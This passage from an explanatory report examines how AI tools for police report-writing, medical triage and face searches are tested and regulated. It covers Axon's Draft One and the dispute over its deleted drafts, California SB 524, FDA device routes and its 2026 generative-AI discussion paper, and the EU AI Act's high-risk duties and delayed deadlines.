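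Measuring how well officers proofread would require three records of each incident: the original draft, the signed report and the full recording. If independent reviewers found 60 errors in 100 drafts, and 15 of them were still in the signed reports, the officers would have caught 75%. Police in Boulder, Colorado, have tried monthly audits that compare AI-generated reports with video. Without the original drafts, such an audit can count the errors left in the reports, but it can't show how many the officers caught or whether the software introduced those that remain.

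### The dispute over unsaved drafts

Draft One doesn't keep the original draft. An Axon product manager quoted in EFF's July 2025 investigation said this was "by design" because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. When officers paste the text into another company's records system and close the browser tab, the draft disappears.

EFF argues that nobody can then tell whether the officer or the software wrote a false statement, or whether officers edit the drafts. An officer accused of lying could blame the AI. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because it required each report to include a disclosure it could search for.

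According to Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of saving only the final, approved report. It added that officers remain fully responsible for the content. Another Axon representative had compared the tool to a word processor, since officers who use one don't have to save every version.

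EFF overstates one part of its case when it says there appears to be no way to export a list of all officers who have used Draft One. The May 2025 user guide explains how to create a report on use by multiple officers in one of Axon's two systems, though that report shows requests and signatures, not what the officers changed. Axon's comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable if the only question is whether the final police report is accurate, because anyone with access to the footage can check that. But the company relies on officers to correct the software's mistakes, and deleting the draft removes the evidence of whether they do. Generating a new draft wouldn't necessarily reproduce the old one, and the software doesn't store any details the officer dictated.

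### Prosecutors' objections and the new laws

King County prosecutors decided in 2024 not to accept any police narrative written with AI assistance, although they hoped the technology would become reliable enough. Fair and Just Prosecution (2025), an organisation that works with elected prosecutors, warned that errors, bias and invented details in reports could affect life-altering decisions. Refusing such narratives avoids the risk from AI drafts if officers comply, but some already use public chatbots without official approval.

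Utah was the first state to require police to disclose AI use in reports, and California became the second on 10 October 2025, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. Utah requires a disclaimer and a certification that the author has checked the report for accuracy. California's law, SB 524, goes further:

- Every page must name the AI program and state that AI wrote the report "either fully or in part", as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains.
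- The officer must sign the report and verify that they have read it and that its facts are correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the text that AI produced alone, for as long as it keeps the final report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage it drew on, according to AGORA's *California SB 524*.
- Vendors may not sell the information that police give them, and the law limits how else they can share or use it.

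A draft doesn't count as the officer's official statement, as the California Legislature (2025) notes in its analysis of the bill. An officer who corrects a false sentence in the draft therefore doesn't have to defend it in court as their own earlier account.

Before SB 524 passed, EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply because it didn't retain the first draft. The requirement to keep that draft addresses EFF's main criticism, because a defence lawyer or researcher who obtains both versions can see what the officer changed. But someone still has to check the footage to find out whether an unchanged sentence is correct or contains an error the officer missed. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the drafts needed for this check, but doesn't require anyone to do it.

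## What the FDA and the EU AI Act ask developers to show

Makers of medical devices face stricter rules than makers of report-writing software because they usually have to give the FDA evidence before selling a device that carries real risk. The EU's AI Act will require evidence for both medical and police systems starting in December 2027.

### How AI devices reach the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall in the middle class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and most reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. A low- or moderate-risk device with no such predecessor can go through "de novo" classification, as IDx-DR did. Devices in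 the highest class need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

A developer can get 510(k) clearance without showing that patients do better, because the FDA compares the new device with an older one. Suppose a program already on sale finds 85% of the suspicious spots on a set of stored lung scans. A rival that also finds 85% could be cleared even if nobody has checked whether patients live longer with either program. Buyers therefore can't take clearance as proof of a health benefit, but requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every device would be impractical, because small benefits, such as the one modelled for AI eye screening, take huge trials to confirm.

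The FDA does not review certain programs that advise health professionals, because Congress excluded them on the condition that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. The exclusion therefore relies on professionals doing the kind of checking that automation bias weakens.

Makers can also get permission for updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes what they will change and how they will test each change. An eye-screening company might plan to retrain its program on photographs from a second camera, name the test images, and promise to keep the old version if sensitivity falls below 87%. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new application. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

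Each new version then has to pass its own test. A good plan also requires fresh images for each test, so that a version can't pass by luck after many tries on the same images.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its web page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for future applications. The paper also doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

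MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and that, according to the US health department, none of them is generative. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says the agency cleared a product with a language-model function in December 2025. The paper describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative device.

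The paper proposes to rate the risk of each function on two axes. The first is what the function does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- information that doesn't direct action, such as a score for future heart risk
- information that directs action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a professional's supervision
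- fully autonomous action

The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases. The FDA would count needless hospital referrals as harmful, as well as missed emergencies. It also wouldn't treat advice as less directive just because it ends with "talk to your doctor".

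*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with the standard way of rating device risk, by the probability and severity of harm. Lenz reasons that less oversight makes an error more likely to hurt someone. That is true on average, but the first axis records only whether a supervisor exists. If software is wrong in 2% of cases, a supervisor who catches 80% of the errors reduces the rate to 0.4%, while one who catches 10% reduces it to 1.8%, yet both arrangements get the same position on the axis. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three device classes.

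### Benchmarks first, then patients

Developers usually test medical software on a representative sample of inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA thinks generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical. The agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with rough equivalents of an exam and then supervised practice.

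In the exam stage, benchmarking, developers would test the finished product as well as the general-purpose model underneath it. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a user rewords a question. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), developers would fix the scoring rules, expert judges and pass marks in advance, as the IDx-DR researchers did with their targets.

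The comparison with doctors has a weakness. An exam is a useful sign of a doctor's ability partly because people who know the medicine can usually also question a patient and explain the answer. In the Oxford study, chatbots' exam scores were a poor guide to how well their users did. Much therefore depends on the second stage, clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five options:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the product on real patients' past messages or records. The wording is authentic, but nobody can answer the product's questions.
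2. Shadow deployment, or silent running, uses live cases. It suits a sepsis alarm, which only reads records. It suits a chatbot badly, because a chatbot whose replies stay hidden can't hold a conversation.
3. Standardised patients are trained actors, who can answer the product's questions.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the product handled real cases. They may miss whatever the patient never mentioned, as Doctronic's reviewers could.
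5. A prospective study, possibly randomised, follows patients who use the product. It can show what they do with the advice and what happens to them.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. That is sensible for a program that drafts text for a specialist to check. But for a chatbot that tells people at home whether to go to hospital, the first four options omit the step where many Oxford participants went wrong.

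The agency also asks how large these studies should be. If 5% of a chatbot's users have an emergency, the 3/n rule implies that ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 6,000 conversations without a missed emergency.

### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift in the patient population or the software.

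Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours accepting less evidence before launch in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues and can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for accepting less evidence before launch, because patients are at risk until someone notices the problem.

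Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot each month and 5,000 of them have an emergency. An update raises the share of emergencies the chatbot misses from 2% to 4%, so it misses 100 more each month. Clinicians review 500 random conversations a month, which include about 25 emergencies. They would need to review roughly 390 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take about 16 months. By then the chatbot would have missed about 1,600 additional emergencies. If the clinicians reviewed 5,000 conversations a month, they would need less than two months. The trade is reasonable only if the FDA can require monitoring on that scale, and Lenz thinks the agency may need new legal powers to require some of it. She says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, although its guidance already allows it.

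The update may not come from the device maker, because many products run on a general-purpose model that another company can change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their own applications. These filings would help careful companies but wouldn't prevent unannounced changes, so device makers would also need contracts that require notice.

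### Disputes over the proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing views, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one industry submission, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective rules for placing a device on them. The Chamber worries that without them, a small difference in classification could bring a much larger burden.

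The Chamber disputes two of the FDA's ideas. First, it objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it, and says the FDA should look at which safeguards come between the output and a clinical decision. The principle is right, but a patient at home often has no safeguard except their own judgement. Second, the Chamber wants tests of specific tasks instead of a general assessment of "competency". Its case is stronger here, and task-specific tests fit Konrad and colleagues' argument for permitting one use at a time.

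Stakeholders were already divided over the FDA's powers in January 2025. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device makers' group AdvaMed considered the existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its routes to market. AdvaMed has also told the FDA that prescriptive new monitoring rules for AI devices could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

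People outside the industry have asked for more oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illness, wants more oversight of chatbots even when companies don't market them for health. Chatbots that aren't marketed for health are currently outside the FDA's remit, so the discussion paper might not affect the ones most people use.

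### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. Many medical devices qualify, including most software that helps diagnose or treat patients. AI can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, remote biometric identification (including police face searches), tools that assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Annex III doesn't clearly cover software that only drafts police reports. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

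Three articles matter most for testing and fail-safe design:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The developer must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and must test against measures and thresholds set in advance. The remaining risk has to be acceptable.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output, and stop the system in a safe state.
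- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the developer must state the accuracy in the instructions. Robustness may come from redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

Article 15 allows a backup plan as one way to achieve robustness but does not require one for every system. None of the three articles sets a minimum accuracy or requires a trial that measures what happens to patients or suspects.

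### What a test can check

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to 66 methods of checking them. It classifies 13 as tests, which measure how a system behaves, and the rest as controls, which examine procedures, documents and design features.

| Article | Tests | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 1 | 8 | Test: watching for new hazards in use. Control: a procedure for reporting incidents |
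| 14, human oversight | 0 | 7 | Control: confirming that an operator can take over |
| 15, robustness | 5 | 2 | Test: causing faults on purpose. Control: confirming that a human fallback exists |

Buscemi and colleagues propose the mapping but call it neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Their example is a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, not a medical or police system.

The FDA's and the EU AI Act's checks on human oversight are too weak for clinics and courts. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand and the pretrial score used in the mid-Atlantic city would both have passed a check for whether a person could step in, although neither safeguard worked well. Developers can test human oversight, for example by planting believable errors for reviewers to catch, as has been suggested for police reports.

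Other duties need judgement even when the measurements are perfect. A test might show that a system misses one emergency in 100, but not whether that rate is "appropriate" under Article 15 or "acceptable" under Article 9.

### Who assesses, and when

Notified bodies, independent organisations that governments authorise to check products, normally assess medical devices. For most uses in Annex III, including tools that predict reoffending, developers assess themselves. Developers of biometric systems may also assess themselves if they have fully applied the official technical standards, but otherwise they need an outside assessment. When the customer is a police force, a public supervisory authority does that outside assessment instead of a notified body.

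The standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into requirements assessors can check, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues reported in 2025 that European standards bodies were still working on them, including those on risk and quality management. Until they are ready, two assessors could reasonably demand different evidence for the same system.

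The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives the standards bodies more time, but it leaves people who encounter these systems without the Act's main protections for up to two more years.

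### A triage chatbot under both regimes

A company might use another company's language model to build a chatbot that asks people at home about their symptoms and tells them to rest, see a doctor or go to hospital.

In the United States, the exclusion for software used by health professionals wouldn't apply, because patients use the chatbot. The maker would probably need de novo classification, since an equivalent product on sale would be hard to find. On the FDA's proposed grid, the chatbot gives information that directs action and would have severe consequences if wrong. In the EU, the chatbot would probably count as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body. It might also count as an emergency patient triage system, which has the earlier deadline.

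The table combines the FDA's proposals, which bind nobody yet, with the EU's duties.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results against preset pass marks | FDA proposal; Article 9 | Users who leave out the crucial symptom |
| Clinical confirmation | FDA proposal; EU medical device law | What patients do with the advice, unless the study follows them |
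| Analysis of foreseeable misuse | Article 9 | Uses that nobody foresaw |
| Means of oversight and override | Article 14 | A frightened user, alone at night, who is the only overseer |
| Stated accuracy and any backup plan | Article 15 | A referral to a clinic that has no appointments |
| Monitoring and control of updates | Both | People who stay home, get worse and never report it |

The maker may also lack the information to produce some of this evidence. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the finished system but may be unable to get the technical details it needs.

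### A police face search under the EU regime

Suppose a police force in an EU country wants to compare pictures from shop cameras with its custody photographs. The developer would have to set acceptable error rates in advance, test the software, state its accuracy and analyse the risks to people's rights. As with the British search tool, excellent test results could still be a weak guide to accuracy in real searches, which use poorer pictures and a larger database that may not include the culprit.

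Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two trained people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police where it would be disproportionate. Both people may still make the same mistake if they look at the same pictures.

Police also may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the software's output. They need authorisation from a court or similar authority for many searches, but not for the first identification of a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime. That exception would cover a search like the one that led to Robert Williams. The rule against relying solely on a match might not have protected him either, because the detective also had the result of a lineup. Detroit's settlement is stricter about relying on matches.

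### The missing American regulator

The United States has no counterpart to the FDA for criminal justice tools, so courts and police can start using a pretrial score, a face search or a report-writing program without a federal agency having to approve it. The yearly checks of PATTERN cover only federal prisoners, and NIST has no power to keep poor facial recognition software off the market. The rules in Detroit, Utah and California apply only there. Elsewhere, a defendant may have to find an error and challenge it in court, often after spending time in jail.
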